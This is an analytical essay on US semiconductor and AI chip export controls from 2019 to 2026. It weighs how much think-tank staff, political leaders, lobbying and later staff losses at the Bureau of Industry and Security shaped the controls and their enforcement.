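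After its people took office, the America First Policy Institute kept asking the administration for more. Its paper *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* praised Trump's AI policies but complained that the federal government had lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to anticipate trends such as rising energy demand. In 2026 the institute also judged CAISI underfunded compared with similar bodies abroad, according to Fortune (2026), although Congress had approved up to $10 million for CAISI that January. A think tank close to Trump was asking for more money for an office that Biden's administration had created, and it based its case on published analysis.

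Private money also supported policy drafting on the right. Jacob Helberg led a group of technology investors and politicians that received funding from Peter Thiel's venture firm, according to the Daily Herald. The group helped draft and promote the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and Helberg and his associates were then preparing an executive order. He later became the State Department's senior economic official under Trump. His path from donor-funded policy drafting to government office is at least as clear as Buchanan's.

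### Payment, access and a missing comparison

Critics often describe all of these cases as donors paying for policy, but the money went by different routes.

| People | Who paid them in the role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan at the White House | Georgetown, reimbursed by the government | Personnel records |
| Some OSTP staff in 2021 and 2022 | Schmidt Futures, indirectly | Politico's reporting |
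| Horizon fellows | Horizon, with early money from Open Philanthropy | Horizon's statements and website |
| RAND staff who worked on the 2023 order | RAND | RAND's statements and a recording |
| Trump officials from Heritage's project and the America First Policy Institute | The government | Public appointments |

Personnel and grant records can show who paid whom, who had access to officials, and when. Dates can also rule out some explanations, since a grant awarded after a policy was drafted cannot have paid for the draft. But the records do not show whether the policy would have been different with someone else in the job. If Matheny had not hired Buchanan, another specialist might have proposed the same chip controls or much weaker ones.

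Reporters also looked for outside influence mostly where there was already a well-known policy to explain. They had little reason to request the records of IPA staff whose proposals were not adopted. Without those cases, no one can tell whether outside-funded staff succeed more often than ordinary officials. The number of articles also overstates the evidence, because Fortune retold Politico's story, Cruz cited Politico, and the Examiner cited Cruz.

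Comparing RAND's drafts with the signed 2023 order would show how much of it RAND wrote, and the White House's options papers might show what the White House rejected. The Examiner could get Buchanan's personnel records through a request to the government, but Biden's presidential records do not open to such requests until January 2030. RAND could publish its drafts at any time.

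## Participants' accounts of the chip export controls, 2019 to January 2025

Personnel records show that Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House, but not who proposed the chip controls, who objected, or when Biden agreed to them. Many participants have described those steps. In 2025 The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations.

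Process tracing means following one decision step by step, through the people and documents involved, and checking at each step which explanation fits. It suits a single case, where statistical comparison isn't possible. For example, if the Taiwan crisis of August 2022 caused the chip controls, nobody should have approved them before that month. If former CSET researchers caused them, the controls should contain ideas that officials already in government did not have. An explanation that fails such a check is probably wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong, because a rival explanation may pass the same check.

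### How far to trust the participants

Officials tend to remember their own work as more planned and more important than it was. Many of those interviewed in 2025 also had reason to defend the controls, because Trump was loosening them at the time. Former officials at think tanks can speak more freely than career officials who could lose their jobs, so the published accounts probably give too much weight to the role of think-tank people.

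Three weeks after the first controls came out, Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security under Biden, said at an event that no company had told him the rule would ruin its business. His remarks are transcribed in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to The Wire China, alarmed companies and allies began calling the White House almost as soon as the rule appeared, and the three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment complained that it put them behind foreign rivals. Both accounts can be true if the companies complained to someone other than Estevez, but a reader who had only the transcript would think that industry had accepted the rule calmly.

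Participants' claims about dates deserve more trust than their claims to credit, because other people and documents can confirm dates. Participants also deserve more trust when they credit a rival.

### What Biden's officials inherited

In 2019 the Commerce Department added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply. The listing hurt Huawei much less than Trump's officials had promised. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told The Wire China that suppliers got around it by arguing that goods shipped from other countries were not American exports. For most chips made abroad, US controls applied only if controlled American content exceeded 25 per cent.

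Trump's officials closed this gap in 2020 by writing a version of the foreign direct product rule for Huawei. Because TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, used American equipment and software, it now needed an American licence to sell Huawei chips made in Taiwan. In the CSET paper *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) noted that TSMC complied, and that no advanced chip factory could operate without American equipment for the foreseeable future.

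The Trump administration put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List in December 2020, after Trump had lost the election. It also pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The first Biden rule imposed extra restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations, four of which BIS had already listed in 2015, under Obama, for work on supercomputers that it believed China used for nuclear weapons.

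Estevez, a Biden appointee with little to gain from saying so, gave Trump's team much of the credit in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. He called the sequence "a continuity of action between Trump One and Biden" and named Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser, as the person behind the earlier steps. Allen went further in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a podcast recorded the day BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule, saying that every Biden control on AI and chips had an antecedent in Trump's first term.

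That is true of the legal tools and the focus on equipment. But the Huawei rule applied to one company, and most other controls let officials choose whether to approve an export. Khan wrote in an October 2020 paper for CSET that officials decided licences for listed technologies case by case, and a few months later that they usually approved them. Trump's officials had never stopped sales of a whole class of AI chips to a whole country.

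Biden also inherited staff, including Liza Tobin, who stayed on as the NSC's China director. Most of the BIS staff who drafted and enforced export rules were career officials. The first Biden rule listed Eileen Albanese, the director of the BIS office that handles national security controls, as the contact for exporters' technical questions. Estevez credited his staff with knowing how to use the legal tools, some of which Congress had provided only in 2018. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra, a newcomer from CSET, was instead the one who knew how to stretch the existing law. Both men were praising colleagues, and a rule this complicated probably required both the staff's knowledge and Chhabra's.

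### From the think tanks to the White House

In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands should refuse to sell China the machines needed to make advanced chips but keep selling it the chips for peaceful commercial use. Under this proposal, the one for which the CSET researchers are best known, China would remain a customer, and the exporting countries could cut off its military and surveillance agencies whenever they chose. Khan and Flynn estimated that such controls would reduce China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent after adjusting for how advanced the chips were.

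In their April 2020 paper, Khan and Flynn praised the Dutch government for having already decided not to renew ASML's licence for its most advanced machines. Chris McGuire, who led research at the NSCAI, also described government action coming before the advice. He told The Wire China that his team saw a weak point in the supply chain, and that the Trump administration had shown that the government had the legal tools to exploit it.

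In a 2021 report, the NSCAI recommended export controls on China. Allen called CSET and the NSCAI the two most influential institutions outside government on such controls. By then Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan and McGuire were all working in Biden's NSC and OSTP.

According to The Wire China, they were told to work on equipment controls as early as Biden's transition. With the backing of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they turned their ideas into a plan, then extended it to AI chips and to foreign companies that might sell such chips to China. Chhabra did much of the work of getting Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to agree. Biden told them to be "surgical", though four people recalled him saying "Go for the jugular" about technological competition in general. He had approved the controls by early 2022.

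Two people remembered a remark that supports this date. At a Christmas party in 2021, while Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine, Sullivan asked why the United States should not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The government applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia in February 2022, so if the story is accurate, a plan for China must have been well advanced by the end of 2021.

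Estevez took up his post only in the spring of 2022, after the president had agreed. A WIRED article, *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, describes Chhabra and Matheny approaching him over breakfast soon after he arrived. Unlike them, he had come from the Defense Department, where he had spent 36 years. He said that Ash Carter, the former defence secretary, had told him to accept the job when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo offered it. He also recalled phoning Martijn Rasser of CNAS, who had written that BIS was the most important agency nobody had heard of. So he did draw on a think tank's published work, but as an introduction to the job.

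In the WIRED article he also says that he and Chhabra "argued all the time" about how broad the controls should be, though never about the direction. This supports the selection objection as it applies to the aim, since the person the Commerce Department chose for the post already agreed with the NSC. It also suggests that the breadth of the controls was open to argument among people who shared the aim.

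### The October 2022 rule and the CSET papers

BIS published the first controls on 7 October 2022 as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule had four main parts, which Allen described in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*:

- Companies needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, and BIS would normally refuse it. A chip was covered if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second test spared the chips in game consoles, which do not need to work together in large numbers.
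- Factories in other countries could not make such chips for Chinese designers if they used American equipment or software.
- American equipment for making advanced chips needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse if a Chinese company owned the factory. The line for logic chips, which do calculations, was roughly the 16-nanometre generation, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. Memory chips had separate limits.
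- Chinese companies could not buy American components to build their own chipmaking equipment.

The rule also stopped American citizens and companies from helping advanced Chinese factories without a licence, even when the goods involved were not American. BIS called the chip control unilateral and offered to replace it if an international body adopted its own.

The table compares the rule with three CSET papers from before or around the time their authors entered government. The advocacy group China Tech Threat summarised the third, a March 2021 study of chipmaking equipment by Khan, Will Hunt and Dahlia Peterson.

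| What the CSET papers recommended | What the October 2022 rule did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normally refuse licences for advanced chipmaking equipment (2020 and 2021) | Did so for advanced factories owned by Chinese companies | Adopted |
| Set the limit at 45 nanometres (2020), or at 28 or 16 for a more lasting effect (2021) | Set it at about 16 for logic chips | The milder version adopted |
| Consider exempting factories in China that belong to American or allied companies (2021) | Judged their applications case by case | Adopted in part |
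| Restrict components for equipment, together with allies (March 2021) | Restricted them without allies | Adopted, alone |
| Impose controls only together with every country that makes the item (2021) | Acted before Japan or the Netherlands agreed | Mostly dropped |
| Use the foreign direct product rule on advanced chips, but sparingly (2021) | Used it on AI chips for the whole of China | Adopted and widened |
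| Keep selling chips for civilian use (2020 and 2021) | Normally refused the best AI chips to every buyer in China | Reversed |
| Vet large purchases of cloud computing (2021) | No such requirement | Dropped |

Khan's 2021 paper gives a reason for the milder equipment limit. He projected that Chinese factories would spend $9.6 billion that year on equipment for chips of 45 nanometres or below, but only $1.1 billion on equipment for 16 nanometres or below. A 16-nanometre limit would therefore cost American, Japanese and Dutch companies far less, and China was not yet trying seriously to build a full set of such machines itself. These calculations could have persuaded an official who had never met Khan, and could also have suited the equipment makers, who wanted the narrowest possible limit.

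The phrase "skin in the game" is poor evidence that Estevez was drawing on Khan's work. Khan wrote in 2021 that the United States could win Dutch and Japanese cooperation by restricting its own technology first and so putting more skin in the game. Estevez used the same phrase in October 2022 to explain why the United States had acted alone. The expression is common, and Estevez said he was repeating what allies kept telling him.

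Acting alone was also a smaller departure from Khan's advice than it appears in the table. Estevez said that only American companies made the 11 or so tools on the new list. If he was right, there were no other producing countries to bring into the controls. Khan had also considered the foreign direct product rule the simplest and most powerful way to control AI chips without allies.

The reversal on civilian chip sales matters most because the ban on AI chips became the best-known part of the policy. Khan had warned that broad controls on chips could "severely and irreparably harm" the American chip industry. He had suggested that exporters first report who was buying AI chips, and that the government restrict the buyers who caused concern. BIS instead banned sales to every buyer in China, but only of the most powerful chips. According to Allen, it did so because China deliberately mixed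 civilian and military technology, and earlier attempts to separate the two had failed. After 2015, for example, a Chinese military university kept building supercomputers with banned Intel chips bought through shell companies.

This reversal is evidence against published analysis as the main explanation. If officials had simply followed the CSET papers, they would have kept civilian sales open. Instead, Khan joined the administration and, according to The Wire China, helped design controls that restricted them. The accounts do not establish whether he changed his mind in office or others overruled him. The CSET researchers gave the government technical knowledge and a way of thinking about the supply chain, but the design of the controls changed after they joined.

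### Yearly revisions, 2023 and 2024

Nvidia soon found a way around the first rule. Its A100 chip performed 312 trillion operations a second and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both tests for requiring a licence. Nvidia made the A800 for Chinese customers. It calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100.

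In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the test for which chips were restricted. The National Law Review reported that the new rule kept the licence requirement for all of China but dropped the measure of data exchange. BIS now relied mainly on "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The A800 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the changes also aimed to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match one restricted chip, while leaving some gaming chips alone.

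Four former officials told The Wire China that the agencies had argued about the limit for months. One person recalled that Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and that the White House and the other three departments rejected this. Raimondo did support another part of the rule, which extended the restrictions to the foreign sites of companies headquartered in China.

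In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking equipment made anywhere, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands, which had introduced their own controls. In January 2025, after reports that TSMC had unknowingly made chips for Huawei, BIS tightened its checks on chip factories.

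CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes these years as a cycle in which each side reacted to the other. Thea Kendler of BIS said that the limits had to change because the information behind them kept changing. A team that stays in place can fix a rule when a company finds a way around it, and with the A800 this took a year. This is what one would expect if staff knowledge mattered, but it could also be explained by pressure from members of Congress, who demanded tougher rules throughout the period, or by Nvidia's sales of modified chips, which made the gap obvious.

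### The AI Diffusion Rule

The main worry behind the chip controls had been sales to China itself, but by late 2024 officials also feared that Chinese companies were getting chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's return to office, BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and restricted the export of the most advanced AI models' weights, as the law firm Kelley Drye explained in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

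Allen explained the system on the CSIS podcast. Eighteen close partners could buy as many chips as they liked, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy none. Every other country could buy the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement to keep its AI industry separate from China's. Orders of fewer than 1,700 chips got faster treatment. A large cloud company could exceed a country's limit if it accepted security conditions, kept at least half of its computing power in the United States, and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country of the middle group. A company with a million chips could therefore place up to 70,000 in Kenya, for example.

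None of the CSET papers proposed worldwide quotas. Khan had recommended tracking AI chips sold to "countries of concern", a much smaller group. The quotas were a response to smuggling and to a growing belief that AI would soon be far more powerful. Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the rule, said that more American chips abroad made leaks to China more likely, while tighter limits might leave markets open to Chinese companies.

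Estevez, who headed the agency that issued the rule, later said he "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors in that rule", although he thought its general method was good. Chip companies complained that the government had given them about ten days to comment on a very complicated policy.

Biden's officials seem to have chosen the rule's form with the next president in mind. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), it took effect on publication, but exporters had 120 days to comply. Allen said that Biden's officials knew they could not implement it themselves. Because the rule was already final, their successors would have to act to stop it. He also compared this with the Trump administration's listing of SMIC after the 2020 election, and Biden's team had apparently learned from Trump's how to leave a policy in place for the next administration.

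### Rival explanations

Biden and Sullivan clearly mattered. Someone senior asked for equipment controls before the new administration began, the president approved the plan, and the White House rejected Commerce's proposal in 2023. Without that backing, the staff's papers would not have become policy. In a speech on 16 September 2022, Sullivan said that staying a few generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that America needed as large a lead as possible. But neither that aim nor Biden's wish for narrow controls settled whether to ban AI chips, because Khan's published plan, which left civilian sales open, would have served both. The controls existed because the leaders wanted them, but their content depended more on the staff's choices.

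The Taiwan crisis came too late to explain the decision to impose the controls, which Biden had approved months before. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island on 2 August 2022, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises. The crisis may still explain why the controls came out that autumn. A former official told The Wire China that China's reaction created an "enabling environment" and made steps already under way more urgent. In August, officials told Nvidia that it would need licences for the A100 and H100. Estevez, however, said at the CNAS event that the timing "just worked out" because the rule was ready.

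The administration also had reason to hurry because Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100 and talks with Japan and the Netherlands were slow. The science policy newsletter of the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the administration had pressed other countries for similar controls and then went ahead without their public commitments. Another CNAS article, *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), discussed whether acting alone had lost the United States cooperation it could have won by waiting. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join in January 2023, less than four months after the rule, although their controls remained looser than the American ones.

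Commerce's resistance had less effect than its legal role would suggest. BIS writes the rules, but Nvidia would probably have kept selling something like the A800 if the department's interest in trade had decided the matter. Estevez, who led BIS, said in 2022 that nobody had ever told him to balance national security against trade. The following year Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused BIS in a published review of too often putting individual companies' interests first. Both men had reasons to exaggerate.

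Both parties in Congress supported the controls, and Republicans mostly wanted stricter ones. Marco Rubio, then a senator, responded to each new set by listing its loopholes. This explains why the controls did the administration little political harm and why it kept tightening them. It explains less about the original design, because most of the pressure that participants describe came after October 2022, when Congress had a policy to criticise. Some members had already been complaining, however, that BIS was too slow to list Chinese companies.

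Lobbying probably explains some of the gaps in the controls. The three big equipment makers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, hired a well-connected lobbying firm and wrote to Congress and the agencies. One person who knew about their talks with the administration said they had played "a very smart game" by cooperating just enough to convince officials that narrow rules would work. The three companies continued to do a lot of business in China. Nvidia refused to accept any limit, according to a former Commerce official, and lost most of its arguments. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024, although Nvidia's sales there almost tripled.

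Khan and Flynn thought that restricting equipment mattered most and that chip sales should mostly continue. After their colleagues had spent three years in the White House, the rules were strict on AI chips and left the equipment makers plenty of business. This is a problem for the personnel hypothesis, because if the CSET group was responsible for the policy, it did best on the part its papers had not recommended. The results better fit a more modest reading, in which the group supplied expertise and companies shaped the limits where they lobbied well.

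The newsletter ChinaTalk's introduction to Slesinger's *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, a reconstruction of the decision, called it remarkable that the controls happened at all, given the influence of Intel and Nvidia. It also described the controls Biden's team produced as legally sound and technically literate, unlike Trump's late and erratic moves against Chinese companies such as Xiaomi and TikTok. This supports the claim that skilled staff matter, but Trump's officials also had some expertise, since they wrote the Huawei rule of 2020, which worked.

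### Without the CSET group

Some restriction on chipmaking equipment would very probably have come anyway. Trump's officials had already pressed the Dutch, listed SMIC and shown with Huawei that the legal tool worked. Biden's team asked for equipment controls during the transition, and the NSCAI had recommended export controls to Congress. A CNAS report also recommended stronger controls on equipment and its components, together with allies. Layton, an advocate of tougher rules, called for limits on equipment sales to Chinese companies and for putting SMIC and two Chinese memory-chip makers on the Entity List. But Layton drew on papers by Khan and Flynn, so not all of these calls were independent of CSET. Without the group, the rule might have taken longer and been less precise, and perhaps covered only listed companies.

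It is much less certain that the ban on AI chips would have happened without the small circle of officials who worked on it. No earlier administration had tried such a ban, and these officials' published plans had advised against anything so broad. When it went through, few other officials thought of computing power as the key to AI. McGuire, who came from the NSCAI, might have pushed for it on his own, but he would have had fewer allies.

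Without the CSET group, a similar ban would probably still have come, but later. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two months after the rule, and within a few months politicians who had never read a CSET paper were talking about AI as a contest with China. A later government could have adopted the same policy by 2023 or 2024, but by then Chinese companies would have been free to buy H100s for a year or more. On this reading, the CSET group mainly brought the ban forward and added technical detail.

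The judgement about equipment is fairly safe, because several independent facts support it. The one about AI chips is closer to an informed guess. It depends on one case, on the recollections of people with a stake in the story, and on an estimate of what other officials would have done after ChatGPT. The accounts also don't identify who proposed extending the controls from equipment to AI chips, a step The Wire China calls "critical". If it was one of the CSET researchers, the case for their influence on that part of the policy is strong. If it was Sullivan or someone at the Defense Department, the researchers may mostly have worked out the details of someone else's idea.

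## Chip export controls after the staff left, 2025 to 2026

Biden's chip team left government with him in January 2025. Over the next year or so, the offices that had written and run the export controls lost many of their remaining officials, including one whom Trump had just appointed. Because Trump was president throughout these later departures, comparing the controls before and after them comes closer to isolating the effect of staff than comparing two presidencies. But much else changed at the same time, especially the trade talks with China and Nvidia's access to the president.

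### The first three months

Trump's team began by planning tougher controls. Hawkins, Koc and Leonard (2025) reported in *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* that Trump's NSC staff, whom a senior Biden official described as receptive, had inherited several unfinished projects from Biden's officials. One was to stop ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory chip maker, from buying American technology. Biden's officials had seriously considered this but dropped it because Japan objected. Trump's officials also pressed Japan and the Netherlands to stop their engineers from servicing chipmaking equipment in China, another of Biden's aims. Some wanted to tighten the AI Diffusion Rule by lowering the number of chips that companies could export without a licence.

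The new team was also considering limits on the chips that Nvidia designed specifically for China. Some of Biden's NSC officials had wanted the same limits, but Commerce Secretary Raimondo had refused. In April 2025 the administration banned sales to China of the H20, the main chip of this kind. The ban went further than Biden's controls. A Trump official later told The Wire China that the administration had restricted a chip that Biden's had not, and former Biden officials replied that they would eventually have done the same.

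These months are the best evidence in the history of chip export controls that staff can carry a policy from one party's administration to the other's. Outgoing officials briefed incoming ones, the incoming ones agreed, and a measure that had failed under Biden took effect under Trump. David Feith, then the NSC's senior director for technology, had worked at the State Department in Trump's first term and at a think tank in between.

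### Who left, and how many

Trump fired Feith in April 2025, after a meeting with the far-right activist Laura Loomer. The administration later closed his directorate, which had done much to design the controls under Biden, and replaced it with a supply chain security team. The Wire China links the dismissal to Loomer rather than to a lost argument about chips. Officials often resign when their policy is already failing, so his firing is a better test than most departures of whether a policy depends on its staff.

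In July 2025 the State Department shut the office of its special envoy for emerging technology, which had helped to coordinate chip and AI policy. It fired the career officials there and reassigned the diplomats. A former State Department official said that even the political appointees were "apoplectic". A spokesperson said the change had sped up decisions and the department had lost no core capability.

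The losses at BIS were larger, though published estimates differ and measure different groups. The Wire China reported in September 2025 that BIS had lost at least 30 per cent of its export control policy and licensing staff through resignations and cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from spring 2026, gave three lower or narrower figures.

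| Estimate | Group | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 per cent | Staff working on export control policy and licences | Reporting in The Wire China, September 2025 |
| Nearly a fifth | The 218 staff of the Export Administration, the part of BIS that writes rules and issues licences | Bloomberg's check of LinkedIn profiles, the BIS website and interviews |
| 19 per cent, or 101 people | Everyone at BIS, compared with 2024 | Federal personnel office |
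| About half | Roughly 85 people in the import-security office | One person familiar with the office |

The 19 per cent is a net figure, so new hires offset some of the departures. Bloomberg's other two figures count people who left. Nearly a fifth of 218 is about 40 people, which would be 30 per cent of a group of about 130. Both estimates could be right if The Wire China's sources meant a narrower set of specialists than the whole Export Administration. Bloomberg may also have missed people who had not updated their LinkedIn profiles.

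The loss of experience probably matters more than the totals. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in the Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025, and some had had three holders. At least 13 senior officials had left, retired or been forced out, and nine of them had worked at BIS for ten years or more under presidents of both parties. The director in charge of semiconductor licences had left, as had at least 15 licensing officers. The Export Administration had no permanent head, because the White House had withdrawn its nominee, Landon Heid. An office that the Biden administration had created to work with allies on export controls was empty.

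The import-security office, which can ban technology from hostile countries from the American market, rests on an executive order that Trump signed in May 2019. Sherman (2026) reports in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* that the office had used its powers only twice, both times under Biden, against the Russian software company Kaspersky and against Chinese and Russian technology in cars. In January 2026 the administration forced out two of the office's key officials. Biden's officials had kept Trump's policy going after his first term, and the office then lost much of its staff in his second.

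Commerce's defenders dispute that BIS has declined. A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23 per cent for 2026, and BIS aimed to add 100 people by July. But most of the new money was for enforcement agents, not the people who write rules and judge licences. International Business Times' *Lutnick Pulled Agents From US AI Chip Security* (2026) reported that by autumn Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had moved some agents who enforced the chip rules to his personal security detail. The department confirmed temporary assignments and cited credible threats.

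### What happened to the controls

The table sets the staff changes beside the main decisions on chips and AI.

| Date | Staff and offices | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Feith's directorate in place | Plans for tougher controls |
| April 2025 | Trump fires Feith | Ban on H20 sales to China |
| May 2025 | Rubio reorganises the NSC | End of enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule; new controls on chip design software |
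| July 2025 | State Department closes its technology envoy's office | Reversal of the H20 ban; end of the software controls |
| August 2025 | | H20 licences in return for 15 per cent of sales; new licences for equipment sent to foreign-owned factories in China |
| September to November 2025 | | Affiliates rule, then its suspension |
| January 2026 | Two import-security officials forced out | Case-by-case licences for the H200 |
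| May 2026 | | Confirmation that a 2023 licence rule still applies |
| June 2026 | | Controls on Anthropic's models |
| November 2026 | | Rule on remote access to chips |

The H20 ban lasted about three months. The administration reversed it in July, according to *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, an article by ITIF, a think tank that favours selling older chips to China. The administration began issuing licences in August, after Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. By September the government had not put the payment into any regulation, and Nvidia's finance chief said the licences let the company ship some chips without paying it.

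The 2022 policy survived this reversal. Biden's rules had never covered the H20, so Trump's officials had ended up roughly where Biden left off, but with a licence requirement and an unusual fee. The H200 decision of January 2026 went further. The H200 is about as fast as the H100, one of the chips that the 2022 rule was meant to stop, and its performance score is more than three times the limit that Biden set in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and for weaker chips already on sale in the United States. Exporters still needed a licence, and the presumption of refusal still applied to faster chips.

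Some decisions tightened the controls. In August 2025 BIS announced that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licences to send equipment to their factories in China, and it placed a similar requirement on TSMC. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not propose removing any existing control. It recommended new limits on the parts used to make chipmaking equipment, in addition to the limits on American-made parts in Biden's 2022 rule.

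The most ambitious attempt at tightening was the affiliates rule of 30 September 2025, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries. Kessler, the under secretary who ran BIS, had championed it. Career staff had warned him that it would be hard to implement, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, though the person familiar with the bureau denied this. Days after the rule was issued, China announced sweeping limits on exports of rare earth magnets, citing the rule as one reason. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed on a one-year trade truce, and BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

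Biden's 2023 controls required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. The Diffusion Rule later restated this requirement, and when Commerce stopped enforcing that rule, exporters were unsure whether the requirement had lapsed. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and still applied. CM Trade Law (2026) described this as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created. The guidance also meant that Trump's officials were upholding Biden's 2023 requirement a year after abandoning the Diffusion Rule.

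In June Commerce used the same legal powers on an American AI developer, Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Lutnick had signed a letter imposing export controls on the company, which ended with its Fable and Mythos models offline. Axios described this as in effect a licensing regime that could reach other developers. Commerce had declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule, which included a general control on the weights of advanced models. Thirteen months later it was controlling one company's models by letter. A letter is quicker than a regulation and needs fewer specialists, but it gives other companies little idea of what they have to do.

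### Licences, listings and investigations

A regulation stays in force even if everyone who wrote it leaves government. Licences, blacklists and investigations need staff to work on them every week, so staff losses should affect them first.

Chip industry figures show a slowdown in licensing. Member companies of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to sell to allies such as Canada and Japan. The average for all BIS licences in 2023 was 38 days, though the two figures cover different kinds of application. BIS processed about 25 per cent fewer licences in 2025 than in 2024. Its defenders pointed out that applications had fallen by 15 per cent and that the government had shut down for 43 days. Even allowing for the fall in applications, BIS processed about 12 per cent fewer licences per application received (0.75 / 0.85 =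 0.88), though the shutdown may account for much of that.

The licensing delays may also have had causes other than staff shortages. Soon after Trump took office, managers told licensing officers to stop processing applications, and the pause was still in effect in March 2025. Kessler then insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, according to several people, whereas earlier under secretaries had rarely looked at individual cases. Companies that complained about delays said he told them to phone him. They said Lutnick often wanted the final word too, though the person familiar with BIS denied that he was involved in this way. If both men had to approve routine licences, the agency would have been slow even with a full staff.

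The record of the Entity List gives clearer evidence that leaders, not missing staff, held up export controls. A Federal Register review reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) found that Commerce had not added any companies to the list in more than a year. The bureau had kept identifying companies. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes Commerce Secretary Lutnick's decision not to list about 100 companies, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. If the bureau had lost too many analysts, it would have had few names to put forward, but it had names that Lutnick would not approve.

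The best-known of the missing names was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Justice Department is investigating whether it illegally diverted Nvidia chips to China. Rogelberg cites a report in The Information that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary sent at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips there in two years. Sources told Curi and Caputo that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce to act since autumn 2025, but Lutnick had resisted because he feared escalating the trade war. They said Kessler answered repeated warnings with "That's a decision for the secretary."

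Commerce's own account is more favourable. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), it said that it had opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and sent agents to inspect Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police the following month. The Justice Department then took the lead. By this account, a case that began under Biden continued under Trump, presumably because the agents were career officials. According to Curi and Caputo, however, the New York Times reported that Kessler had abruptly stopped an investigation after Nvidia intervened. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without the case file.

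Former Commerce officials also complained in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) of "chaos", "micromanaging" and failures to act on evidence of smuggling. They had grievances, but their complaint fits the other evidence. They mostly blame the people in charge.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule dealt with a gap that Biden's officials had also left open. Export law covers shipments, but a Chinese company can rent time on a chip in a Malaysian data centre without importing it.

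Under the new rule, according to Morrison Foerster, anyone exporting, reselling or transferring an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies to chips anywhere in the world, and also when a data centre that had none of these customers later takes on such customers.

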